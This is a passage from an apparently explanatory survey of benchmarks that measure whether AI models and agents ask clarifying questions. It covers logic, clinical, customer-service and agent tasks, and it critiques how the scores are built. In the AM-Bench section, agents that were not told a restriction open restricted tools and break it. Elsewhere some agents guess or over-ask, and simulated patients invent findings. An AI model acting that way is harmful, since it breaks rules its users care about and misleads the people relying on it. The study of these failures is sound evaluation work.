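| gpt-oss-120B, high reasoning effort | 5.1 | 90% | 95% | 82% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.8 | 41% | 68% | 27% |
| Qwen3-30B | 3.7 | 28% | 62% | 23% |

Gemini 3 Flash answered 68% of the problems correctly but had enough information for only 41%. The correct answer is always yes or no, so guessing at random on the other 59% would have brought its accuracy to about 70%. The same calculation for Qwen3-30B gives 64%, close to its actual 62%. The correct answers these models gave without enough facts look like guesses. This is even clearer in the gene-regulation tasks, where the model predicts whether a gene will end up active or inactive. With four facts missing, Qwen3.5-35B never gathered enough information, yet it was right 48.5% of the time.

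Final sufficiency doesn't penalise unnecessary questions, so a model that asked about everything would score 100%. GPT-5 scores far higher than Gemini 3 Flash in the table partly because it kept asking questions, and in 82% of its conversations it asked more than it needed to. Gemini 3 Flash was better at identifying the one missing fact. Final sufficiency therefore needs to appear beside the number of questions or the rate of over-asking, much as an ask rate needs a comparison with clear requests.

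The ranking of models also depends heavily on the subject, so a score from one kind of problem is a poor guide to how well a model will ask questions in another. With three missing facts, GPT-5 reached final sufficiency in 96% of logic problems but only 60% of those about a single gene. The figures for Gemini 3.1 Pro were 38% and 96%. Gemini asked roughly three questions per problem in both subjects, but in logic they were often the wrong ones. GPT-5 averaged only 2.3 questions on the gene problems, so it probably often stopped too soon.

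### Stopping too soon and recovering from a bad question

To see how much of the failure came from stopping early, Huang and colleagues rejected any answer that a model gave before asking k questions, but let the model choose what to ask. On logic problems with three missing facts, this raised Qwen3-30B's final sufficiency from 28% to 53%. GPT-5-mini rose only from 86% to 89%, which could be chance. Some weaker models can evidently find more of the facts than they do by default. But the rejection also signals that the model has too little information, and a real user who doesn't know what the model needs could not give that signal.

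In the logic problems, a bad first question did little damage if the second question asked for a needed fact. The researchers compared these conversations with ones in which the first question succeeded. Final sufficiency differed by no more than 5 percentage points for 12 of the 14 models, and by no more than 10 for any of them. The comparison leaves out conversations in which the second question also missed, so it doesn't show that models usually recover from a bad start. When one fact was missing, models that asked good questions early tended to do best, but when three were missing that relationship disappeared, and the models that asked more questions did better.

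In the logic and gene-regulation tasks, models allowed the same total number of questions often gathered more of the information they needed when they spread the questions over several turns instead of asking several together. This makes sense where one answer affects which question is worth asking next, as in the version of the animal game where eggs come first.

In school mathematics the effect could go the other way. Several models did well when they could request all the missing quantities together but stopped too soon when they had to ask for them one at a time. With four quantities missing, gpt-oss-120B asked for only 2.4 on average and reached final sufficiency in 60% of the standard problems. This is probably because a problem usually needs the same quantities whatever their values, so waiting for an answer doesn't help and each extra turn is another chance to stop too soon. A test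 that allows only one question per turn, or only one turn, will therefore favour some models and some tasks. Real users may also prefer to answer several short questions in one message.

### When the order of questions matters

For the clinical tasks, Huang and colleagues turned 59 diagnostic procedures from textbooks and guidelines into decision trees. In one simplified tree for pelvic pain, the path depends on whether the pain is acute or chronic, then on findings such as a pregnancy test or an examination of the abdomen with a camera. Each task reveals the start of a patient's path and hides its last one to four findings. The model receives a list of permitted questions, some of which belong to other conditions, and a list of possible recommendations, but not the tree itself.

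The missing facts are less clear-cut here than in the egg problem. In a branching tree, the findings that matter depend on earlier answers. The hidden findings are therefore the ones needed for this patient, and they might not settle the case of another patient whose case begins the same way. The test compares the model's questions, and their order, with the path through the tree that fits the patient.

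Models did better when they followed that order. With three findings hidden and ten irrelevant questions on the list, GPT-5-mini chose the right recommendation in 82% of the cases where it obtained every finding in that order, and in 62% of the cases where it obtained them all in a different order. There were about 60 cases in each group. Qwen3-30B showed a similar difference, 70% against 50%, on fewer cases.

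Huang and colleagues conclude that asking in the wrong order lowers accuracy even when the model eventually learns everything it needs. Their evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because the models chose the order themselves. A model that knows the procedure for pelvic pain is more likely both to ask in the right order and to interpret the findings correctly, so this knowledge could explain the higher accuracy even if the order made no difference.

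A second experiment gives some support to this explanation. The researchers gave the models all 59 procedures to consult, which raised GPT-5-mini's overall accuracy from 56% to 88%. When it gathered every finding, it was now right in 98% of cases if it followed the correct order and 93% if it used another order, though there were only 15 cases with another order. The gap remained larger for the smaller gpt-oss-20B, at 75% against 63%. A more direct test would give a model the same findings in different orders and see whether its recommendation changed.

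The open procedures also help separate medical knowledge from skill at asking. Even when given the relevant tree, GPT-5-mini missed 12% of the cases with three hidden findings and Qwen3-30B missed 29%. The trees used the same wording as the tasks, so a model helping a doctor with a real library of guidelines would have a harder job.

### Certainty against realism

These tests differ from real conversations, which do not come with a list of variables. QuestBench shows the model its possible questions, and so does most of MT-InfoSeek. In the logic, mathematics and gene-regulation tasks, the answerer is a program that never misinterprets a question or gives a false answer. By default it picks the permitted answer that reveals least, but a person might not know the answer at all.

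In the logic and gene-regulation conversations, Huang and colleagues also tell the model that the opening facts are insufficient and that it must ask before answering. Removing this reminder lowered final sufficiency in the logic tasks by 14 percentage points for the small Qwen3-4B and by less than one point for GPT-5-mini. The results obtained with the reminder are therefore little evidence of whether weaker models would ask without it.

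In return, the tester knows exactly which fact was missing. Lee and colleagues' stricter definition of ambiguity changed many of AmbigQA's labels, but x₀ is needed to work out how many eggs Janet has, however ambiguity is defined. The tester can be this certain only once the problem has been written as rules, though. QuestBench's translators sometimes wrote different equations for the same school problem, and Li and colleagues discarded problems that the translators interpreted in a way that disagreed with the original answer.

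The artificial tasks can also make models look worse than they would in ordinary use. A QuestBench logic problem has an average of 38 attributes and 48 rules, and few people make requests where finding the missing fact takes so many steps. The school problems, which current models handle well, are probably closer to everyday omissions. A model that scores low on the logic tasks struggles to search a complicated set of rules for what is missing, but it might still ask a customer for a delivery date.

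Everyday requests can also be harder because the missing piece may not be the value of a variable. *AM-Bench* (2026), a test of software agents, distinguishes gaps in the goal, the context and the constraints. Someone who asks an agent to tidy a shared folder may not have explained what counts as tidy, which folder they mean, or whether the agent may delete anything. No program can prove which of these the agent should ask about first, but a tester can write the full request, remove one part and compare the results. *AM-Bench* does this by judging the complete and incomplete versions of each task against the same intended outcome.

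## Simulating the person who answers

When a model words its own questions, the test needs a way to interpret and answer them. A simple program could do this in the logic problems, because the model chose from a fixed set of facts. A patient case has no such set, since the model may ask when the pain began, whether it wakes the patient at night or what the patient ate for dinner. The test's builder therefore has to decide how the simulated user finds an answer, how much it says beyond what was asked, and what it says when the record has no answer. Each decision can raise or lower the model's score.

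### Looking up, improvising or selecting

The simplest simulated user is a script that pairs each expected question with a fixed reply. It invents nothing and treats every tested model alike, but it fails when a model asks a sensible question that the script's author did not foresee. A language model that has the record and replies freely can handle almost any wording and sounds more like a person, but it may make things up. A compromise is to let a language model interpret the question but reply only with facts from a list.

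Li, Balachandran and colleagues compared three simulated patients for MediQ, all running on GPT-3.5. The "direct" patient received only the record and the question. The "instructed" patient was told to answer truthfully from the record alone and to decline if the answer wasn't there. For the "fact selection" patient, a model first split the record into single facts, and the patient then picked at most two that answered the question.

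| Simulated patient | Factuality | Relevance | Win rate with human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 55.9 | 75.5 | 36% |
| Instructed | 62.8 | 78.6 | 37% |
| Fact selection | 89.1 | 79.9 | 64% |

Factuality is the percentage of a reply's statements that the record supports. The researchers split each reply into single statements and compared each one with the statements in the record, using embeddings, which represent the meaning of a sentence as a list of numbers. A statement counted as supported if its similarity to any statement in the record reached 0.8 (identical sentences score 1). To measure relevance, they asked the simulated patient a question based on each fact in a record and checked how closely the reply matched that fact.

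The direct patient did invent facts. When asked about changes to its medication, it claimed to have started insulin the week before, although according to the record the patient took no medication. But the factuality score probably exaggerates the advantage of fact selection, which copies sentences from the record and so matches it almost automatically. When asked about similar episodes in the past, the direct patient correctly replied "Yes", but that resembles no sentence in the record. Human raters also compared pairs of replies to 500 questions, but their ratings can't be used to check the size of the advantage because they were told to mark down yes-or-no answers. The relevance scores are similar, so fact selection seems to help mainly by preventing invention, not by making the patient better at understanding questions.

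Selection also makes grading easier. *ClarQ-LLM* (Gan, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses a simulated user for 310 tasks, such as taking a food order. In that task, a customer asks for garlic bread and a pizza, and the tested model has to find out the type of bread and the type and size of the pizza. The customer's possible replies form a tree, so the reply about sauce becomes available only after the customer has chosen the pepperoni pizza. The language model playing the customer may add a few words to an informative reply but must include the original human wording, so a program can check which facts the tested model obtained. When two students questioned this simulated customer, it gave a less than ideal reply in about 1% to 2% of conversations.

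### Volunteering facts or only answering

If the simulated user reveals only what the model asks for, the tester can credit every new fact to a question. If the simulated user volunteers facts, as in the experiment by Laban and colleagues, a model can succeed without asking useful questions.

Even a patient that selects facts can reveal too much. The record of MediQ's example patient, the woman with trouble sleeping, lists going to bed early and being unable to fall asleep as a single fact, so when asked what time she goes to bed, she reports both. The tested model already knew about the sleeplessness, but in another case this bundling could give away a decisive symptom. The limit of two facts per reply can make the patient reveal too little. A doctor who opens with "Tell me about your symptoms" learns at most two facts, so the test favours narrow questions over the open ones that doctors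 often start with.

A strict simulated user can be harder to deal with than a person. In ClarQ-LLM, GPT-4 often asked, "Is there anything else I need to know?" Human customers usually replied with something important they had not yet mentioned. Gan and colleagues barred the simulated customer from volunteering information this way, because a model could otherwise collect everything by repeating that question. GPT-4 completed 38% of the English tasks with human customers and 30% with the simulated one. The researchers attribute the difference to this strictness.

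The rule is reasonable for measuring whether a model can identify what is missing, but it makes the result a poor estimate of how the model would do with people, who often respond helpfully to a vague question. A builder who wants some realism can decide in advance which facts the simulated user volunteers and when, so that every tested model gets the same help.

### When the record holds no answer

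Patient records are short, and models ask about many things the records don't mention. MediQ's simulated patient then replies that it cannot answer and asks the model not to repeat the question. This is consistent with the record, but a real patient would know whether she had a cough. These exchanges can also clutter the conversation. GPT-3.5 often repeated questions that the record could not answer, and deleting the unanswerable exchanges raised its diagnostic accuracy by about two percentage points.

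Another option is to treat anything missing from the record as absent and have the patient say "No". This works if the record lists every symptom, but otherwise it can wrongly rule out a disease. *MedRoundsQA* (Mohamed, Heakl and colleagues, 2026) mixes the two policies. When the researchers chose a model to play the patient, they counted "No" as the correct reply about a symptom missing from the record, but their published patient prompt tells the model to say it is not sure. A doctor would draw different conclusions from these two replies.

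*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft's Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark, in which the simulator invents answers that are missing from the published case. The benchmark uses 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The tested model may question the patient and order tests, and a language model called the Gatekeeper supplies the results. At first the Gatekeeper replied "Not Available" when the case did not mention a finding. Because doctors writing up a case report the tests that mattered, this reply could suggest to the model that it was on the wrong track. It also discouraged reasonable routes to the diagnosis that the original doctors had not taken. The Gatekeeper now invents a result that fits the rest of the case and doesn't reveal that it is invented.

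Physicians reviewed 508 of the Gatekeeper's replies, both real and invented, looking for hints, premature disclosures and interpretations that a test result would not include. They flagged eight as potentially problematic but agreed that none leaked the diagnosis. This is good evidence that obvious leaks are rare, but finding none in 508 replies is still consistent with a true leak rate of up to about 0.6% per reply. At that rate, about one in nine cases would contain a leak if each case involved 20 replies.

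Invented findings can distort an evaluation in ways that this review would not reveal. The Gatekeeper has access to the final diagnosis, so the results it invents may match a textbook description of the disease more closely than the real patient did. A medical test that would have been inconclusive in the hospital could then point towards the answer. The Gatekeeper might also invent a normal result where the real one would have been abnormal, which would mislead a model that ordered a sensible test. Nobody can check such results against the patient. If the Gatekeeper invents a new result in each run, two models that order the same test may also receive different results. Saving and reusing each invented result would prevent this inconsistency, and marking invented results in the log would let the tester count how often a diagnosis depended on them.

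### Controls against invented symptoms

In *MedDialogRubrics*, Gong, Fang and colleagues (2026) simulate a patient that works from a list of single facts, as in MediQ, but may give a plausible answer when the list doesn't cover the question. To keep the patient consistent with its record, a second step checks each reply against the list. If the patient claims to smoke but is listed as a non-smoker, the system blocks the reply and warns the patient model to correct it. The warning stays in the model's instructions to keep it from repeating the mistake.

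With ordinary prompting, the simulated patient's hallucination rate was 12.9%. Restricting it to the list of facts reduced this to 7.6%, and adding the correction step reduced it to 4.9%. If 4.9% is the rate per reply and errors occur independently, a 12-turn consultation has about a 45% chance of containing at least one hallucination. Because the correction step looks for contradictions, it may miss an invented symptom that the record neither supports nor contradicts. Gong and colleagues describe the simulation as free of hallucinations, but their figures do not support this.

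### Patients who communicate differently

Two people with the same illness may describe it very differently. To study this, Mohamed and colleagues converted 1,387 exam cases into structured records and had a language model play the patient, presenting the same record in personas that vary in education, command of English, mood and occupation. They withheld the diagnosis from the patient model. Because the record stays fixed, a difference in accuracy between personas cannot come from one group having harder cases.

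Diagnostic accuracy rose by 7 to 8 percentage points from the lowest level of patient education to the highest. Broken English lowered accuracy, and mood had a modest effect that varied between models. In one heart failure case, a patient with little education talked about eating too much salt, and the model settled on a vague stomach complaint. A better-educated patient with the same record emphasised rapid weight gain and swelling, which led the model to ask about breathlessness when lying down.

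The doctor may receive different facts from different simulated patients even when the record is the same. The prompt asks for one to three sentences per reply from a patient with elementary schooling and five to eight from one with medical training. The medically trained patient may also suggest diagnoses, and its sample reply names two gallbladder conditions. The manual worker tends to play down symptoms. Some sample replies contain medical history, such as a father with abdominal cancer, which the patient model could copy into an unrelated case. The 7 to 8 points therefore combine the effects of vocabulary, length, emphasis and hints about the diagnosis.

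Some of this may be realistic, since patients with medical training do volunteer more. But the result doesn't show that models understand plain language less well. To test that, a builder could select the facts for each reply, then have a second model reword them for each persona. If the rewording left the facts intact, any remaining difference in accuracy would come from the wording.

### How simulated users differ from people

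Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play airline and shop customers in 165 tasks, and had 31 language models play the same customers. GPT-5.2 was the customer service agent in every case. It succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people, but its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose simulators, up to 77.8%.

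The simulated customers tended to give names, email addresses and order numbers all at once, where a person might just ask for help with a return. They were also more polite and less inclined to complain when the agent made a mistake. Very short messages made up 29% of the human turns but only 1% of GPT-4o's. Revealing everything at once is especially damaging to a test of clarifying questions, because it leaves no missing information for the model to notice. The study did not vary this habit separately, so it doesn't show how much of the 14-point difference comes from it.

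ClarQ-LLM's simulated customer made the task harder than people did, so simulated users do not always make a model look better than it would with people. The effect depends largely on the rules they follow. A more capable model is not necessarily a more realistic user. Zhou, Sun and colleagues combined measures of behaviour, task success and ratings into a score out of 100 for how closely users match. Different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other, and the best simulator scored 76.0. They then rewrote one simulator's prompt to imitate the human habits they had observed. In a trial on 50 tasks, its score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 because some behaviours became more like people's and others became less so.

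Another approach is to train a model on real users' messages. The 2026 survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* reports that such models make assistants look substantially worse and so expose weaknesses that cooperative simulators hide. In the customer-service tests, however, UserLM-8B, a model trained to imitate users, scored only 62.0 for realism and sometimes opened by introducing itself as the customer service agent. The agent being tested did worse with it than with people, which the researchers attributed to the simulator's trouble following complex instructions. A low score for the assistant therefore doesn't prove that the simulated user is realistic.

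Simulated users also tend to be too patient. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out that in the usual set-up they cannot abandon their assigned goal. A real person may leave after the fifth question. A simulator that always replies hides this effect of asking too many questions, so the tester has to count unnecessary questions separately.

### Checks before using a simulated user

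The following checks cover the main ways a simulated user can spoil a test. Some come from the studies above, and others follow from the faults those studies found.

| Check | How to run it | Sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the simulator | Have two or three different models play the user in the same cases | The tested models change rank, or their scores shift by more than the differences of interest |
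| Audit transcripts | Compare a sample of replies with the record, including replies late in long conversations | Replies contradict the record, add symptoms or leave out a fact the model asked for |
| Test for leaks | Ask only irrelevant or empty questions, then ask for a diagnosis | Accuracy rises above the starting-information score |
| Ask about missing facts | Put questions that the record cannot answer | The user switches between "no" and "not sure", or its wording shows which questions matter |
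| Rephrase questions | Ask for the same fact in several ways | The user answers one wording and refuses another |
| Compare personas | Count the facts revealed in reply to identical questions | One persona reveals more facts or suggests the answer |
| Bring in people | Repeat a small set of easy and hard cases with human users | The ranking or main conclusion changes |

Swapping the patient model is informative only with enough cases. With GPT-4o as the doctor, Mohamed and colleagues tried three models as the patient on 100 cases, and diagnostic accuracy was 29%, 30% and 31%. This suggests that the choice of patient model has no large effect, but a sample of that size could miss a difference of several points, and the effect of education was only 7 to 8 points. Because they tested only one doctor model, they also could not tell whether a different patient model would change the ranking of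 doctors.

Builders can test their checks by planting faults in simulated users. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) planted ten faults in simulated users working with agents on software, documents and other projects. One user revealed all its requirements at the start, another pursued the wrong goal, and others stopped too early or accepted broken work. The researchers then applied four existing sets of measures for judging simulators. Two sets detected six of the faults, one detected five, and the measures from the customer-service study detected none. None of the four sets detected when the user favoured a particular agent, although this favouritism changed the agents' scores and ranks.

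Together, the researchers' measures detected all ten faults, but they were designed with such faults in mind, and some failed on individual faults. For instance, stopping conversations early made the simulated users look more like real people on average, because the normal simulator wrote more messages than people did. A simulator can therefore match the average length of human conversations even if its users leave before the model has asked what it needs to know.

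## Testing agents that can ask before they act

An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a web browser or a command line, to carry out a task over many steps. Unlike in a conversation that ends with an answer, a wrong assumption can spoil every later step that depends on it. The agent can find some missing facts with its tools, so it shouldn't ask about those. The person who assigned the task has probably turned to other work, so each question interrupts them and holds up the task until they reply.

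### Missing facts in a long task

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, give the example of an agent that spends 30 steps on a quarterly report before learning that the user meant fiscal quarters. To measure the harm from such delays, they removed information from agent tasks and supplied it at different points in the run, without waiting for the agent to ask. A task counted as solved if at least one of three runs succeeded. Agents solved 78% of short tool-use tasks with a missing goal when they learned the goal 10% of the way through, 50% when they learned it 30% of the way through, and 39% when they learned it 70% of the way through. They solved 40% without ever learning it and 80% with complete instructions from the start.

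Timing mattered less in code repair, where agents that learned the goal at the 90% mark still solved 71% of tasks, compared with 46% for agents that never learned it. Timing made no clear difference in simulated office work, but agents solved only 20% of those tasks even with the goal stated. The abstract's claim that an answer after the midpoint is worse than none is too strong, since the detailed results show this in only a few small groups.

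The same researchers ran three models through 100 office sessions each and let them decide when to ask. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, and its first question came 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, typically at the halfway point, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

Asking later can be sensible if the agent uses the time to gather information. In *Ambig-SWE*, agents could ask the simulated user which files to change, but they could also find this out by reading the code. Claude Sonnet 4 got this information from the user on 12% of issues, and two weaker models, Deepseek-v2 and Llama 3.1 70B, on about 30%. The Claude Sonnet models tended to read the code first and then ask about things they could not learn from it, such as how the program should behave. Sonnet 4 learned about as much from four questions as Qwen 3 Coder did from six.

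Exploring its environment can also show an agent that it needs to ask a question. In one task from *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026), the agent has to count "quick pit stops" in a racing database, and it can learn that nothing defines "quick" only by searching. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps in such tasks when it had access to the databases, but about only 11% when it could read just the request. A test that covers only the start of a run will therefore miss some of the best questions.

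### Removing details from tasks that agents can do

*LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to turn complete agent tasks into incomplete ones, called variants. Scale AI released the method in February 2026 with 285 variants.

The method has three steps. First, a language model picks out removable details and scores each one 0, 0.5 or 1 for criticality and for guessability. Criticality measures how badly a wrong value would damage the result, and guessability measures how easily the agent could recover the right one. A detail's priority is its criticality × (1 − guessability). In a payroll task, for example, the agent cannot guess what to call the output file, so that name has a priority of 1 × (1 − 0) = 1. The agent might find the attendance file by listing the folder's contents, so that file's name has a priority of 1 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.5.

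In the second step, the model deletes one or two details and smooths the wording. One payroll variant still names the two input files and asks for a spreadsheet with a "Total Earnings" column, but no longer tells the agent to calculate each employee's earnings. A sensible agent might infer this step from the column title, so the builder cannot tell from the text alone whether the deletion matters.

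The third step is to find out by running agents on each variant, generally three times. The outcomes determine its class:

- **Outcome-critical:** every run fails.
- **Divergent:** at least one run succeeds, but the runs end in different states.
- **Benign:** every run succeeds in the same way, so the agent can evidently infer what is missing.

The researchers discard a variant if deleting the detail creates a different but valid task. For example, if "find all users aged 18 to 34" becomes "find all users", an agent that lists everyone has followed the new instruction.

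Of the 285 variants, 121 are outcome-critical, 94 divergent and 70 benign. They come from three existing benchmarks. MCP-Atlas tests the use of online tools, TheAgentCompany simulates office work and SWE-Bench Pro consists of code repair tasks. The table gives the average share of tasks that the tested models solved at least once in three runs.

| Benchmark | Complete instructions | Details removed | Details removed, agent may ask |
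|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | 96% | 44% | 73% |
| TheAgentCompany | 66% | 30% | 37% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 91% | 73% | 79% |

On MCP-Atlas, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 100% of the tasks when they were complete, 47% when details were removed, and 78% when details were removed but it could ask a simulated user. Outcome-critical variants made up half of the 100 MCP-Atlas variants and accounted for 28 of the 31 points gained, as success on them rose from 14% to 70%.

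The 100% partly reflects how the researchers chose the tasks. They kept only tasks that Opus 4.5 and two other models had each solved at least once in three runs. Some of those successes were probably lucky, so rerunning the complete tasks might give less than 100%. The gap between 78% and 100% may therefore overstate how much the agent lost through poor questions.

Three runs are also too few to classify a variant with confidence. An agent that solves a variant 20% of the time has about a 51% chance of failing three times in a row, which would make the variant look outcome-critical. The label also depends on the model. Without asking, GPT-5.2 solved none of the outcome-critical SWE-Bench Pro variants, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45%. GPT-5.2 solved every divergent and benign variant there, which suggests that its own runs determined the labels. If so, some of its improvement from 69%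 to 91% when allowed to ask could be luck, because it was retrying tasks selected for its earlier failures.

The prompt told agents that the task might lack critical information and that they should ask for any missing details. The ask rates therefore measure how often agents ask when invited to, as in the tests that gave models the option of asking about ambiguous questions. Even with this prompt, Gemini 3 Flash never asked a question on SWE-Bench Pro.

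### Gain per question

Two agents can gain equally from asking questions even if one interrupts the user far more often. To account for this, Pu and colleagues divide the percentage-point gain in success rate by the number of questions asked. On MCP-Atlas, Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 both gained 32 points. Sonnet asked 186 questions in 300 runs, a gain of 32 ÷ 186 ≈ 0.17 points per question. GPT-5.2 asked in 280 runs and averaged 1.73 questions in each, or about 484 in total, a gain of 32 ÷ 484 ≈ 0.07 points per question. With 100 variants, each point represents one more solved task, so Sonnet needed about 6 questions for each extra task and GPT-5.2 about 15.

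Gain per question can make an agent that rarely asks look better than one that solves more tasks. On TheAgentCompany, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest gain per question, 0.24, but it asked in only 18% of runs and gained 4.8 points in total. GPT-5.2 gained 6.5 points, with a gain per question of 0.04. Evaluations therefore need to report total gain as well.

The ratio also doesn't account for how much the agent could have gained. With details removed, Sonnet 4.5 fell from 87% to 39% on MCP-Atlas, so its 32-point gain recovered two-thirds of the loss. GPT-5.2 fell from 100% to 42%, so the same gain recovered 55%. The ratio doesn't measure the user's effort either. One message may contain four questions, and confirming a file name takes less effort than explaining a company's overtime rules.

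Because the ratio is an average, it also doesn't show how much the last few questions helped. Another experiment by Pu and colleagues gives some idea. They added notes about the user to Sonnet 4.5's prompt on MCP-Atlas. One described a busy executive whom the agent should interrupt only to avoid a factual failure, another a user who was working on other tasks but was available, and a third a user who was waiting to answer questions. This experiment measured the gain in average progress, which gives credit for partly completed tasks.

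| Description of the user | Questions in 300 runs | Gain in average progress (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Busy executive | 124 | 16.7 |
| No description | 186 | 23.3 |
| Working, but available | 241 | 23.8 |
| Waiting to answer | 266 | 25.6 |

Describing the user as waiting led to 80 more questions than giving no description, but raised the score by only 2.3 points, or about 0.03 points per extra question. The average across all 266 questions was still nearly 0.10 points. These small differences between runs may be partly due to chance, but they suggest that most of the extra questions achieved little.

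Sonnet asked a third fewer questions when the user was a busy executive, and the gain fell by 28%. The gain would have stayed the same if Sonnet had dropped only its useless questions, so telling an agent that the user is busy evidently makes it ask fewer useful questions too. Sonnet did show some judgement about when to ask, averaging 0.99 questions per run on outcome-critical tasks for the waiting user and 0.22 on benign tasks for the executive.

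A judge model also looked for seven types of failure in the runs where agents asked something. Poorly worded questions were the most common, ranging from 45% of these runs for Gemini 3 Flash to 97% for GPT-5.2. This was mainly because agents combined several questions, which some users may prefer. Questions about the wrong thing affected 35% to 47% of runs. The judge found that GPT-5.2 asked too much in 38% of its runs and that Gemini 3 Flash asked too little in 31%. The remaining types were bad timing, misreading the reply and failing to use it.

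In runs where the agent asked but still failed the task, the rate of asking too little rose from 26% to 48% on average. This is consistent with missed questions causing failures, but harder tasks could also lead to both more missed questions and more failures.

### Coding tasks with missing requirements

Ambig-SWE is built from 500 real bug reports and feature requests, which GPT-4o shortened. Its main comparison forces agents to ask questions, so a separate experiment tests whether they can tell when a question is needed. Each agent receives either the original or the shortened report. When the prompt merely allowed questions, Claude Sonnet 4 asked none on 44% of the shortened reports and asked needlessly on 8% of the originals. When the prompt called questions critical to success, these rates fell to 18% and 3%. With the same prompt, Llama 3.1 70B asked questions on 93% of the originals,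 and Qwen 3 Coder asked no questions under any prompt.

These models date from 2024 and 2025. The experiment covers only questions asked in the first three turns, so an agent that reads the code before asking may be counted as having failed to notice the missing information. The shortened reports are also easier to recognise as incomplete than many real ones, because GPT-4o tended to remove code and error messages that people include even in vague reports.

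In their later study of software questions, Vijayvargiya and colleagues found that asking more questions did not necessarily help, because irrelevant or unusable details in the replies offset what the agent learned from the extra questions.

In HiL-Bench, an agent has to work to find the gaps in a task's requirements. Each of the 300 tasks, half code repairs and half database queries, has three to five requirements that are missing, ambiguous or contradictory. If a question targets one of these gaps, a simulated user answers it. Otherwise, the simulated user replies "irrelevant question". The main score combines recall, the share of gaps the agent resolves, with precision, the share of its questions that are relevant. Trinh and colleagues also used a version of this score as a training reward.

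Opus 4.6 solved 91% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts when it was given every answer in advance, but only 39% when it had to ask. It resolved 61% of the gaps, and 54% of its questions were relevant. GPT-5.4 fell from 86% to 17% and resolved only 23% of the gaps. In code repair, every model solved less than 10% of the tasks when it had to ask.

These drops are large in large part because an agent has to resolve every gap to pass. If an agent has a 61% chance of resolving each of four gaps, it resolves all four in about 14% of runs. Its chance of doing so at least once in three runs is about 36%, close to Opus 4.6's 39%. An agent can therefore find most of the gaps and still have a low pass rate. The share of gaps resolved is a better measure of how well an agent asks.

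UserBench, which Cheng Qian and colleagues introduced in 2025, concerns preferences instead of technical requirements. As Pu and colleagues describe it, the simulated user begins with an underspecified goal and reveals preferences over several turns. An agent can find a missing file by searching a folder, but it usually has to learn a preference from the user. This makes it harder to excuse a low score on the grounds that the agent was reasonably looking for the answer itself before asking.

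### Finishing the task and obeying the rules

An agent can finish its work and still break a rule that the user forgot to mention. *AM-Bench*, from October 2026, therefore scores completion and compliance separately. To succeed, an agent must produce the required result through the required steps (completion) and obey the intended restrictions (compliance).

The benchmark has 48 tasks, each with one complete version and six in which the goal, context or constraints are ambiguous or missing. A program checks every version against the original restrictions, even where the agent can no longer see them. The researchers tested five models in each of four harnesses, the programs that supply a model with context and carry out its tool calls. They ran each combination of model, harness and task version three times, for a total of 20,160 runs. The examples in the table come from three tasks.

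| Version | Example | Completion | Compliance | Success | Estimated success if questions got answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | Count the lines in this file | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Ambiguous goal | Pick a suitable summary of this file | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Missing goal | Names the file but not the task | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Ambiguous context | Refers to "available" sources, not the authoritative one | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
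| Missing context | Also omits how to submit the report | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Ambiguous constraint | Bans secret material but presents a private profile as useful | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Missing constraint | Drops the ban and suggests using whatever seems useful | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Unclear goals mostly stopped agents from finishing. Unclear context also reduced completion and used the most computation, probably because agents searched through alternative sources. Unclear constraints barely affected completion, so checking only the finished work would have missed the damage they caused.

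The 0% for missing constraints looks worse than it is. In the meeting-scheduling example, the agent is not told that certain material is off limits, and the prompt encourages it to use any "readiness or validation material that appears useful". The restricted tools have exactly those names. An agent that opened them was following its instructions, so the result is weak evidence of whether agents respect rules they could reasonably have inferred.

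Agents in AM-Bench received no reply to their questions, so the researchers estimated how they would have performed with answers. When an agent asked a question during a run, the researchers replaced that run's result with the average for the same task, model and harness under complete instructions. This assumes that the reply would have supplied everything missing and that the agent would have used it as well as if it had known from the start. Agents in LHAW often did worse than this assumes, so the estimates are probably optimistic.

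The estimates also imply that agents asked questions in roughly a third of the runs with missing goals but only about one in twenty of those with missing constraints. An agent that doesn't know what to produce has an obvious reason to stop and ask, but nothing prompts it to ask about a rule it has never seen.

The harness affected the ask rate more than the model did, largely because of NullClaw. Agents asked questions in 26.6% of underspecified runs in NullClaw, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three harnesses. NullClaw's actual success rate was 2.3 points lower than that of OpenAI's Codex, but its estimated success rate with questions answered was 6.4 points higher. The best harness therefore depends on whether someone is available to answer.

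The effect of changing the harness depends on the model. Moving from the OpenClaw harness to NullClaw raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's average success on underspecified tasks by 8.6 points but lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's by 8.1. With complete instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna were the two most successful of the five models, but on the underspecified versions they came fourth and fifth. A published score therefore applies to a particular combination of model and harness, and a ranking on complete tasks may not hold for incomplete ones.

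The ranking can also depend on how repeated runs are scored. Codex succeeded in at least one of three runs on 36.1% of the underspecified versions, compared with 28.1% for NullClaw. But NullClaw succeeded in all three runs more often, on 12.1% compared with 9.7% for Codex. For an agent that will act only once, success in every run is the more relevant measure.

### Actions that are hard to undo

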